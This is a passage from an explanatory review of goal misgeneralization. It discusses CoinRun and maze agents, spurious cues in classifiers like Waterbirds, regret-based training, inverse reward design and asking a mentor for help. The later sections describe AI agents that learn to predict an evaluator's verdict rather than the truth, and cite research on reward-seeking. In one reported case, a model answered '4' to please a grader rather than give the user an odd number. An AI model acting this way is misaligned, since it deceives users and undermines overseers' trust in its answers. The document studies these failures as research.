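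Classifiers can also train on edited examples. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a method that identifies a likely misleading cue from what a model's errors have in common, then edits that cue in the training images. When the method used a library of exact edits, such as swapping the background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.1% to 93.5%. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 80.0%. Across the datasets with a known background, only 14% to 43% of the accepted generated edits changed the background to the other type. As with ACCEL at α = 0, success depended on whether the edits could produce the missing cases.

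### When removing one cue strengthens another

Waterbirds has one built-in cue, but ordinary images have many, so Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. For each type of car, *GRIT* (2025) lists 3,610 images where both cues match, 190 where only the background doesn't match, 190 where only the object doesn't match, and 10 where neither matches.

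Many methods that reduced reliance on one cue increased reliance on the other, which Li and colleagues compare to Whac-A-Mole. This may not show up in worst-group accuracy, because the worst group is usually the one in which both cues are misleading, so they also measure how far accuracy drops when only one cue is misleading. In the comparison in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), *Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 28.4% to 55.8%. In Alavi's own runs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and eliminated the drop for unusual backgrounds, but increased the drop for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

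A simple linear model explains how this can happen. Alavi gives each feature a strength s, and the model classifies an image correctly if

s_real + (sum of s for cues that match the label) − (sum of s for cues that don't) > 0.

Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2. An image with the wrong background but the usual object scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the model classifies it correctly. If training removes the model's reliance on the object, the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the model gets the image wrong, because the object no longer offsets the background. Images with both cues wrong improve from −3 to −1 but are still misclassified. Once training removes the model's reliance on both cues, every image scores 2.

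In this model, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in other groups. Results from real networks mostly match this. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark added as a second cue, training against the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training against both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

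### Whether a regret search escapes the problem

In the ideal case of Theorem 2, a regret search works against every proxy at once, because a policy with low regret in all levels cannot be following a proxy that loses much of the intended reward in any of them. If an agent switched from one proxy to another, its regret would rise in the levels that separate the new proxy from the intended goal, and the adversary would then select those levels.

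A practical search can do this only if its generator or its edits can separate the new proxy from the intended goal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known shortcuts can push a classifier towards unknown ones. In one of Alavi's experiments, the training images contained eight cues, and after edits that covered four of them, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Similarly, a CoinRun editor that moves the coin but never changes its colour can't reveal that an agent is pursuing anything yellow.

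The nearest test for agents involves two related proxies, going to the exact corner and searching near it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in the disambiguating training levels to a region around the corner, then tested the mouse with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained on a fixed mixture did poorly for every size of region. The regret-based methods replayed these levels more often, and in some cases their agents learned to fetch the cheese wherever it was. But none of the gridworlds combined two unrelated proxies, so the argument that regret search avoids the Whac-A-Mole problem is still mainly theoretical.

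The search may also miss cues that agree with one another. With eight cues in each image, Alavi found that changing one rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that looked only for changed answers detected no cues in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the classifier's confidence detected all eight. Regret is closer to the first test, because it depends on what the agent does. If an agent finds the coin partly by the wall behind it and partly by the colour of the ground, a level that changes only one of these may produce no regret, and the search would then discard it.

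## When the intended goal has not been specified

A program can calculate regret only where someone has specified the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method assumes that a developer can train in disambiguating levels once a search has identified them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the intended goal.

The paper supports its assumption about training by pointing to simulators and learned models of environments, which let developers train in a very wide range of situations. It is less confident about the reward, which may be wrong in exactly these corner cases, and suggests that future work could treat the intended goal as underspecified there.

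A disambiguating level therefore needs both a situation in which the proxy and intended goals lead to different behaviour and a reward that favours the intended behaviour. Moving the coin in CoinRun provides both, because the 10-point reward moves with it. In other environments, a designer can easily build the situation but still have no such reward.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so the mouse had to recognize the line by sight. They then tested it in mazes with two new objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

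Training did not establish whether colour or shape was the correct guide, because "go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" earned the same return in every training level. α was therefore zero whichever goal the designer had in mind. The team calls the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines and not gems.

Regret depends on which goal the designer intended. Suppose a maze contains a line and a yellow gem, the right object is worth 10 points, and touching either object ends the episode. A mouse that goes to the gem has a regret of 10 if the designer wanted lines, but 0 if the designer wanted yellow objects. A search for high-regret mazes would replay this maze repeatedly in the first case and discard it in the second.

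Langosco and colleagues conclude that a correct training reward wasn't enough here, and that specifying the intended behaviour may require more varied levels or a training method with different built-in tendencies. But more variety helps only if someone first decides what the mouse should do in the added levels.

### What the mouse had learned to look for

Even the choice between colour and shape is a guess about which goals the agent might have learned. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and evaluated them on over 10 million episodes. They found that the original environment shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore not have seen the red line in some of the original trials.

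The researchers built a cleaner version of the environment with a small maze, no dead ends and pure colours. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted a rate of 80% as a full preference.

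Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the team replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, so the seed alone could change whether an agent appeared to prefer colour or shape.

The explanation is probably how computers store colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. A green line on a black background doesn't appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid can find only the gem. If the agent relies on the green grid instead, it can find both objects and tends to choose the line.

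To check this, the team trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a green line and a red line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

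Few designers would have listed "go to whatever is bright in the green grid" among the goals an agent might learn from their reward. Some outcomes were also very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a handful of agents would almost certainly miss such a case.

The 2022 preference for colour doesn't hold generally either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach objects such as a red cross in an 8-by-8 maze and then met pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. Shape tended to influence their choices more than colour did. A score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

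These agents had fairly consistent preferences about questions that their training had left open. The preferences also depended on the order of training. When an agent trained on one object and then on another, features of the earlier object kept some of their value, and swapping the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. If a designer leaves a choice open, the agent's network, seed and training history will usually determine it.

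### Rewarding one choice

A designer could add mazes with a yellow gem and a red line and reward the mouse for reaching the line. With enough of these mazes, the mouse should learn to go to lines. Rewarding the gem instead should teach it to go to yellow objects. Both behaviors would fit the original training levels perfectly, so the new reward sets the goal from then on rather than revealing which goal was right in those levels.

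CoinRun's designer had settled the intended goal before anyone moved a coin, so the reward for the coin does not decide the goal in this way. Anyone who knew only that the agent should collect the coin would reward the same behaviour wherever the coin lay. But two people who knew only that the mouse should reach the yellow line could disagree about the gem without contradicting the instruction.

This is a difference of degree, because every instruction leaves some cases undecided. "Collect the coin" specifies what to do about a coin on a ledge, but not what to do in a level with a gold coin and a silver one. A level can therefore reveal a mistake only if the designer's instruction covers it, and a designer may not notice when a new level isn't covered.

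Deciding on a goal late is fine if someone does it deliberately. The danger is that the program needs a number for the reward even when nobody has chosen the goal. If a programmer copies the old rule that touching a line earns 10 points, the new mazes will reward shape even though nobody has considered whether they should. Regret-based training would then thoroughly train the agent to pursue shape. Tests that used the same rule wouldn't expose the problem, because the finished agent would have almost no regret in any level.

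### Images without a settled label

A landbird on water has a correct label because its species doesn't depend on the background, which is also why Jo and colleagues could find labelling errors in Waterbirds. For the gem and the red line, no fact established before the reward is chosen could make that reward wrong.

Medical images often have settled labels too. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show a thin drain that doctors insert as treatment. A classifier may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The training set may not include any X-rays of a collapsed lung without a drain, but the correct label for such an X-ray still depends on the lung, not on what the developer prefers.

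Some image datasets leave the intended goal as unspecified as the maze does. Lee and colleagues use a dataset in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, every image in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the other pairs a one with a truck. A zero joined to a truck has no correct label until someone specifies whether the classes refer to digits or vehicles. Lee and colleagues chose vehicles, but the training images fit digits equally well.

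Even Waterbirds required a decision of this kind. The dataset classes a kingfisher as a landbird although it lives by water, and a different team might have chosen another rule. But the rule covered every species in the dataset before training began, so every minority image had a definite label.

Classifiers can therefore have this problem too. Their standard tests mostly avoid it because researchers start with labelled objects and then skew how often each cue appears with each label. An agent's designer usually starts with a reward that works in ordinary levels and only later discovers situations it doesn't cover.

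### Unstageable, unasked and undecided cases

The missing reward can have different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

In an unstageable case, the designer knows what the agent should do but can't create the training situations that would teach it. For example, a hospital can't rehearse every emergency with a robot that is still learning, and a designer may be unable to move the coin if the level generator is closed.

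In an unasked case, the designer hasn't thought of the situation but would know the answer at once. For example, someone who trains a delivery robot on grass and dirt may never mention lava, but would know that the robot shouldn't drive through it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes such a designer, who knows the true reward only implicitly and writes down an approximation of it.

In an undecided case, the designer has not yet settled which goal is intended. A designer who only ever thought about yellow lines, for example, may have no view on whether colour or shape mattered. Asking the designer would force a decision, which might depend on how the question was worded.

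Research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to infer the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour, offers a more exact way to tell these cases apart. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of this ambiguity.

Representational unidentifiability comes from the way we write rewards down. If R gives the reward in each state, then

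R′ = aR + c, with a > 0,

leads to the same best behaviour in every environment of the kind they study. Whether the reward is in dollars or cents makes no difference. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour at all, since nothing the person does could be a mistake. No further observation removes this kind of ambiguity, but among rewards that do vary, it is harmless.

Experimental unidentifiability means that the observed situations are too few or too similar to separate rewards that really differ. In one example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square, x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square on the way, y, gives a smaller reward. A maze with different walls can show that y is rewarding too, and another can show that the person prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

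If an experimenter can choose any rules of movement, Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough to recover the reward to any desired precision, apart from the representational ambiguity. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Offer direct choices between pairs of states, and keep the winners for the next round, until one state is known to be the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
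2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the person is indifferent, which shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, where the largest reward was 10, the best single-maze method still left an average error of more than 5 points in the worst-estimated square.

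In the line maze, the intended goal is experimentally unidentifiable from the training levels, because they don't show whether colour or shape matters. If nobody has asked which one is intended, a question about one maze with a gem and a red line can remove the ambiguity. If the environments that would separate the two goals can't be built, the problem resembles the restricted version of Amin and Singh's, in which the experimenter can use only certain environments. Several rewards may still fit after the experimenter has tried all of them.

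The theory assumes a person who already has a reward function, so it does not cover cases the designer has not decided. If the designer has no reward function, the procedure will still produce one, because it turns any consistent set of answers into a reward. Amin and Singh similarly note that a person for whom every state is equally rewarding may behave in any way, including a way that looks like a definite preference, so no method can rule out that the person is indifferent. A designer who answers at random or on a passing impression could also appear to have a definite preference.

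### Two rival rewards from unrewarded levels

In an unasked case, the designer needs to know what to ask. Armstrong and colleagues address this with ACE, short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation", the method behind the improved CoinRun agent described earlier. It starts from an agent trained with every coin at the right-hand end, then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and stores the images from its first 50 steps in each. It gets no information about reward.
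2. The algorithm compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin.
3. The agent either pursues the average of the two candidates, or shows a person one high-scoring image for each and lets the person pick.
4. If the person picks one, the agent trains on that candidate for another 100,000 steps in the new levels.

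One answer was enough to choose between the candidates. The "prudent" agent, which pursued the average of the candidates without asking anyone, collected 65.42% of the coins, about halfway between the rates of the standard agent and the agent trained on the chosen candidate.

If nobody has yet asked the person what they want, asking works well, because someone who wants coins can choose between two images in seconds. The agent still needs access to the new levels, both to form the candidate goals and to train on the chosen one. ACE removes the need for a reward in those levels, but it doesn't help with a situation that nobody can stage or observe. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it produces the two candidates, so outsiders can't judge how often one of them would be the intended goal. In the line maze, a question about colour and shape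 wouldn't reveal that an agent is looking for brightness in the green grid.

An agent can pursue the average of the candidate goals without anyone deciding which one is intended. This works when the agent can satisfy both goals, or satisfy one without doing much worse on the other. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, touching either the yellow gem or the red line ends the episode, so the agent can't reach both. Averaging "reach yellow" and "reach a line" makes each object worth half a reward, so the best policy is to go to the nearer one, which may not be what anyone wanted.

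### Classifier heads that disagree

The classifier counterpart of ACE is DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They give the example of a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand. It might sort the images by animal or by background, and the label of a single cow in a desert would show which is right. DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the same features. Its training loss is

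Σ L_label(f_i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_balance(f_i),

where f_i is the prediction of head i, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

The label term trains every head to classify the labelled training images correctly. The middle term uses unlabelled images in which cue and label don't always go together. On these images, it lowers the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. It doesn't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another head would still be using the same feature. The last term prevents a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

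In the cow example, one head can learn to classify by animal and another by background. The program then ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, a person labels the top few (16 in most of the experiments), and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds after removing all 240 minority training images. With two heads, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of independently trained networks. Choosing the better network of an ordinary pair gave only 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing, and the labels are useful only if the heads have already learned different things.

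Most methods in earlier sections need minority images because they train the classifier on them. DivDis uses labels from the new images only to choose between heads it has already trained, so it needs far fewer. With 4 of these labels, it did better than two methods that trained on 128, including last-layer retraining. On the images that combine digits and vehicles, one well-chosen label was enough to find the better head.

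DivDis needs few labels, but it depends on having unlabelled minority images. It also does less well when the training set already contains some minority examples. On the ordinary version of CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% with or without group labels for tuning. *Just Train Twice* reached 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them.

Like the question in ACE, the labelling step decides a case that the designer had not specified. The designer can at least see from the two heads that a decision is needed. Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose between the heads without new labels, by highlighting the part of an ordinary training image that each head relies on. One head relies on the digit and the other on the vehicle. The designer can then choose the feature directly, when they might otherwise have settled it through a handful of labels without noticing.

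### Caution where the reward was never meant to apply

Sometimes an agent has to act before anyone can tell it what the intended goal is. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat its given reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but as reliable only in the kind of environment the designer had in mind. Their example is a delivery robot that trains on grass and dirt and later encounters lava.

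The method represents a reward by a list of weights, one for each feature, such as grass or lava. Write w̃ for the weights the designer stated and w for a candidate for the true weights. The robot assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × value under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

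P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w).

Two candidate rewards that differ only in how bad they make lava give every training route the same value, because the training environment contains no lava. The stated reward is then equally likely under both, so the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, whatever weight the designer gave it. The robot becomes less uncertain about grass, because the stated weight for grass affected its behaviour in training.

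The robot then samples candidates from this distribution and chooses the route with the best worst-case result across them. In tests where lava covered about 5% of the map, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It could avoid lava even when it had only raw sensor readings and no designer-provided feature for lava. The task was much harder for every method when the robot first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

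Another of their tests is very close to the line maze. Two sensors agree about every square in training, but in the test environment some squares look like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The stated reward doesn't show which sensor to trust, so the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize. The same reasoning carries over to colour and shape:

| Object | Value if colour counts | Value if shape counts | Average | Worst case |
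|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow gem | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red line | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the maze contains a yellow line, a cautious mouse goes to it. If it contains only the gem and the red line, each has a worst-case value of zero, so the mouse has no reason to go to either. Going to neither is probably right while the intended goal is unspecified, but then the mouse does nothing useful.

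Caution gives some protection in all three cases because it doesn't require training on the new situation or an answer from the designer. However, it also makes a system avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. The answers would settle cases the designer hadn't been asked about before.

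The method also needs at least one candidate reward close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in each square, there might be no set of weights that matched what the designer wanted. And the robot has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which was feasible in small grids but would be much harder in a game like CoinRun.

### Asking an expert during deployment

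For cases where training environments cannot separate the proxy goal from the intended goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work in which the agent asks for help after training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then let it ask an expert for help in levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the agent asked, the expert chose its next action.

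The simplest rule was for the agent to ask for help whenever it was unsure. The team measured uncertainty in five ways, for example by whether the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold taken from ordinary levels. With every measure, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it made very few requests, and the results did not differ significantly between measures.

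But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, which was the only difference from training. An agent can turn back in CoinRun, but in a hospital or a chemistry laboratory, the mistake might already have done harm by the time it asks.

The team also used a program that detects unusual observations, either in the raw images or in the agent's internal features, to decide when the agent should ask the expert for help. This worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty rules. Random requests probably work because many come early in the level, while the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

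Trinh and colleagues also trained two programs on the test levels themselves to see how much better the timing of handovers could be. Both far outperformed the other methods, and even the expert playing alone. The program that received the raw images handed over 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The program that received only the original agent's internal features handed over more often without a coin in view (13.4%) than with one (6.1%). It tended to hand over near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

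This suggests that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin, so no rule based on them can detect that the coin is in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin made no discernible difference to their critic, which supports the same conclusion. The agents that most need help may therefore be the least able to recognize that they need it. In the line maze, too, most agents went quickly and consistently to the gem, so a rule that requests help only when the agent hesitates might never request it.

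The experiment is also limited as evidence about cases that can't be staged, because its expert was another agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins and a correct reward. This expert stood in for a human supervisor, who wouldn't need that training but would have to spend time and attention helping. Trinh and colleagues did not count this effort in the reward and compared methods at equal rates of asking for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for the harder version of the problem, in which an agent must learn when to hand over control without meeting the expert during training.

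Asking for help suits unstageable and unasked cases, as long as the supervisor can recognize the right action and answer in time. In an undecided case, the supervisor would have to choose the goal on the spot. Two supervisors shown a maze with both a gem and a red line might choose differently, and a policy trained on their answers would then learn from a reward that depended on who answered. The designer has to choose the goal once, for all such mazes, before the answers can serve as training data.

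## When the evaluator cannot tell the two goals apart

A designer who hasn't decided between colour and shape has to choose one as the goal before rewarding either. Other goals are already clear, but nobody can reward them reliably. "Report what is true" has a definite right answer, but the evaluator has to know that answer to reward it. The proxy goal "say what the evaluator will accept" differs from this goal exactly when the evaluator is mistaken, and an agent that pursues the proxy can then earn as much reward or more.

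### Correct code and code that passes review

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer labels each training snippet, and the agent earns a reward when its answer matches the label. The designer hopes the agent will later judge harder code whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to detect.

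If every training label is right, an agent that predicts whether code is correct and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict give the same answers throughout training. When code has a subtle bug that the engineer would miss, the first agent answers "incorrect" and the second answers "correct". The paper calls the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

This case is easy to stage, unlike a hospital emergency. The designer can put any amount of subtly broken code into the training set, but the engineer will mark it as correct. In the paper's terms, the bug is latent for the engineer, who can't observe it directly. A designer can base rewards only on what an evaluator observes.

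Better tools can make latent facts observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A more thorough set of tests might similarly reveal some bugs, which would turn a misjudged snippet into a disambiguating level with the right reward. According to the paper, some facts of interest will probably never become observable.

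### Three results on ambiguous training

Training on a reward U has goal-environment ambiguity with a rival reward Ũ if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for both. This is slightly stricter than having only non-distinguishing levels, because the best policies for each reward must also be best for the other. The rival diverges substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U.

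Lemma 1 combines the two conditions:

Suppose training may return any agent that is optimal for a goal U in every training situation. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, it may return an agent that pursues Ũ in new situations.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U in training, so its performance there gives no reason to reject it. But it does badly on U in the situation where the two rewards diverge.

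The paper then adds an evaluator. The agent earns 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An honest agent reports the answer it considers most likely. For a capable enough agent with enough information, that answer is also true.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere:

If training is indifferent between agents that are optimal in the training situations, it may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

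Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator that already makes mistakes in training:

If some of those mistakes are learnable, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer.

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given everything the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Random mistakes usually don't meet this definition, because the honest answer is still the one most likely to match the evaluator's verdict.

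Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all tasks that meet three conditions: the agent makes a single decision, the best decision depends on the situation, and the decision affects the reward only directly. Answering a question meets these conditions, but CoinRun doesn't, because each move changes where the agent is next. Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 don't need these conditions. The paper assumes throughout that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true for very advanced systems.

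### When adding levels strengthens the proxy

A small example shows how the two theorems are related. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 snippets contain subtle bugs, that the engineer judges the other 900 correctly, and that the agent can recognize every bug. The table gives the points three policies earn.

| Subtle bugs the engineer misses | Tell the truth | Call every subtle bug "correct" | Predict each verdict |
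|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 980 | 920 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 920 | 980 | 1,000 |

When the engineer misses no bugs, telling the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward, which is the ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2. When the engineer misses some bugs and the agent can tell which, predicting the verdict earns strictly more, as in Theorem 5.1. If the agent can't tell which bugs the engineer will miss, telling the truth still earns the most reward until the engineer misses half of them. An agent that gets better at modelling the engineer can therefore learn to predict mistakes that used to look random to it.

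The same arithmetic applies to disambiguating levels in general. Suppose each level is worth 1 point, and let w be the fraction of disambiguating levels in which the reward wrongly favours a fixed proxy. The intended goal's average advantage over that proxy is

α(1 − w) − αw = α(1 − 2w).

With α at 10%, the advantage is 0.06 points per level when w is 20%, and −0.06, which favours the proxy, when w is 80%. Doubling α doubles either figure, so a designer can't tell from the share of disambiguating levels whether adding more of them will help.

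A search for high-regret levels could make this problem worse. If the program calculates regret from the engineer's labels, an honest agent has high regret on exactly the snippets that the engineer misjudged. The search would store and repeat those snippets.

Theorem 5.1 does not rule out an honest agent, because it applies only to agents that are exactly optimal. If the engineer misjudges 20 of 1,000 snippets, an honest agent loses 2% of the reward. Training that stops within 2% of the optimum may still return that agent, just as it may leave a proxy in place when disambiguating levels are rare. The proof also covers only the training situations, so an agent could learn the engineer's mistakes as separate exceptions and tell the truth about unfamiliar code.

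### Wrong labels in a classifier's minority group

The classifier counterpart is a training set whose wrong labels fall mainly on minority examples. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this subgroup-concentrated label noise in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. In their model, each group g has its own label error rate η_g. Most earlier work on label noise used the same rate for every group.

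Even a few wrong labels can do damage if they fall on the examples that separate the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose someone had labelled 42 of the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds as landbirds. Less than 1% of all 4,795 labels would be wrong, but a classifier that uses only the background would agree with 42 of those 56 labels, while one that recognizes the birds would agree with only 14. Sorting the images by label and background would also put the 42 in "landbird on land", the largest group. A code snippet with a missed bug is hidden in the same way, because it is recorded as correct code.

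Methods that repeat the training images a first model got wrong also repeat mislabelled images. Jo and colleagues found that concentrating label noise in minority groups substantially weakened even a method designed to handle both label noise and spurious cues.

Their own remedy uses a small reference set with trusted labels, in which minority groups have most of the weight, rather than the model's errors. Optimal transport finds the way to reshape the training set into the reference set with the least total movement. It gives each training image i a score f_i, which is low if more weight on that image would bring the two sets closer together. The image's weight in training is proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), where the constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The method compares images only with reference images of the same label, so a waterbird labelled "landbird" should match poorly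 and get little weight.

Qiao and colleagues also tested their reweighting method on corrupted labels, and it gave almost all the mislabelled minority images a weight close to zero. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, even when 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were corrupted. They advise developers with a limited labelling budget to spend it on the quality of the small trusted set.

Anyone who can recognize a waterbird can supply such a set, but the engineer can't supply one for the snippets, because it would need correct labels for those the engineer misjudges. A later crash or a formal proof might settle some of those labels, but the evaluation would then no longer rely on the engineer alone.

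An experiment on image classifiers comes closer to the case of a fallible evaluator. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, had a weaker model (the teacher) label images for a stronger model (the student). They used Waterbirds and three other datasets, and varied the share of minority-group images among those the teacher labelled.

Adding minority images increased the student's lead over a teacher trained on balanced groups. With a teacher trained on the original, unbalanced data, the student still did better than the teacher if its own images were equally unbalanced, but its lead shrank as the minority share rose towards 50%. The teacher didn't change, so the student must have got worse. This is fairly direct evidence that minority examples can do harm when their labels come from an evaluator that relies on the cue.

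Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the images it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher less severely. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% relative to the original student. With the biased teacher, this selection removed a disproportionate number of minority images. The team credits part of the improvement to removing them, although the usual advice for classifiers is to give such images more weight.

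### A proxy that correct rewards cannot penalize

A better evaluator would solve the problem with the code snippets, but it would not remove another proxy goal, "do what the grader rewards". The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Earning high reward isn't enough, so a CoinRun agent that just runs right isn't a reward-seeker.

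The behaviour is easiest to see when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered "4".

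When a level's reward is correct, the grader rewards whatever is best for the intended goal, so a capable reward-seeker does it and has zero regret. This is true of a moved coin, cheese in any square, or a bug that the engineer catches. No correctly rewarded level can be disambiguating for this proxy, so α stays at zero however many such levels a designer adds. A level with a wrong reward does separate the proxy from the intended goal, but it rewards pursuing the proxy. Højmark and colleagues accordingly warn that the standard remedy, adding inputs on which the proxy and the goal diverge, may fail against reward-seeking.

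Regret-based training doesn't help either, since a reward-seeker already has the lowest possible regret in every graded level. It could deviate from the intended behaviour in a level without a grader, but such a level has no reward to train on. A developer could disguise a graded level as an ungraded one, but this would penalize only agents that fell for the disguise.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

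Ordinary tasks can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that pursues the intended goal, so Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about its grader:

1. They generate documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party is the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European Union law.
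2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each style appears.

Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents. These describe what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so that a copy can't simply imitate a model it has read about. The styles are neutral choices, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact one-line expression called a comprehension. If G is the grader, D the other party and R the rate at which style f appears, the grader gap is

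R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f).

If comprehensions appear in 90% of solutions when the grader prefers them and in 20% when only the users do, the gap is 70 points. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

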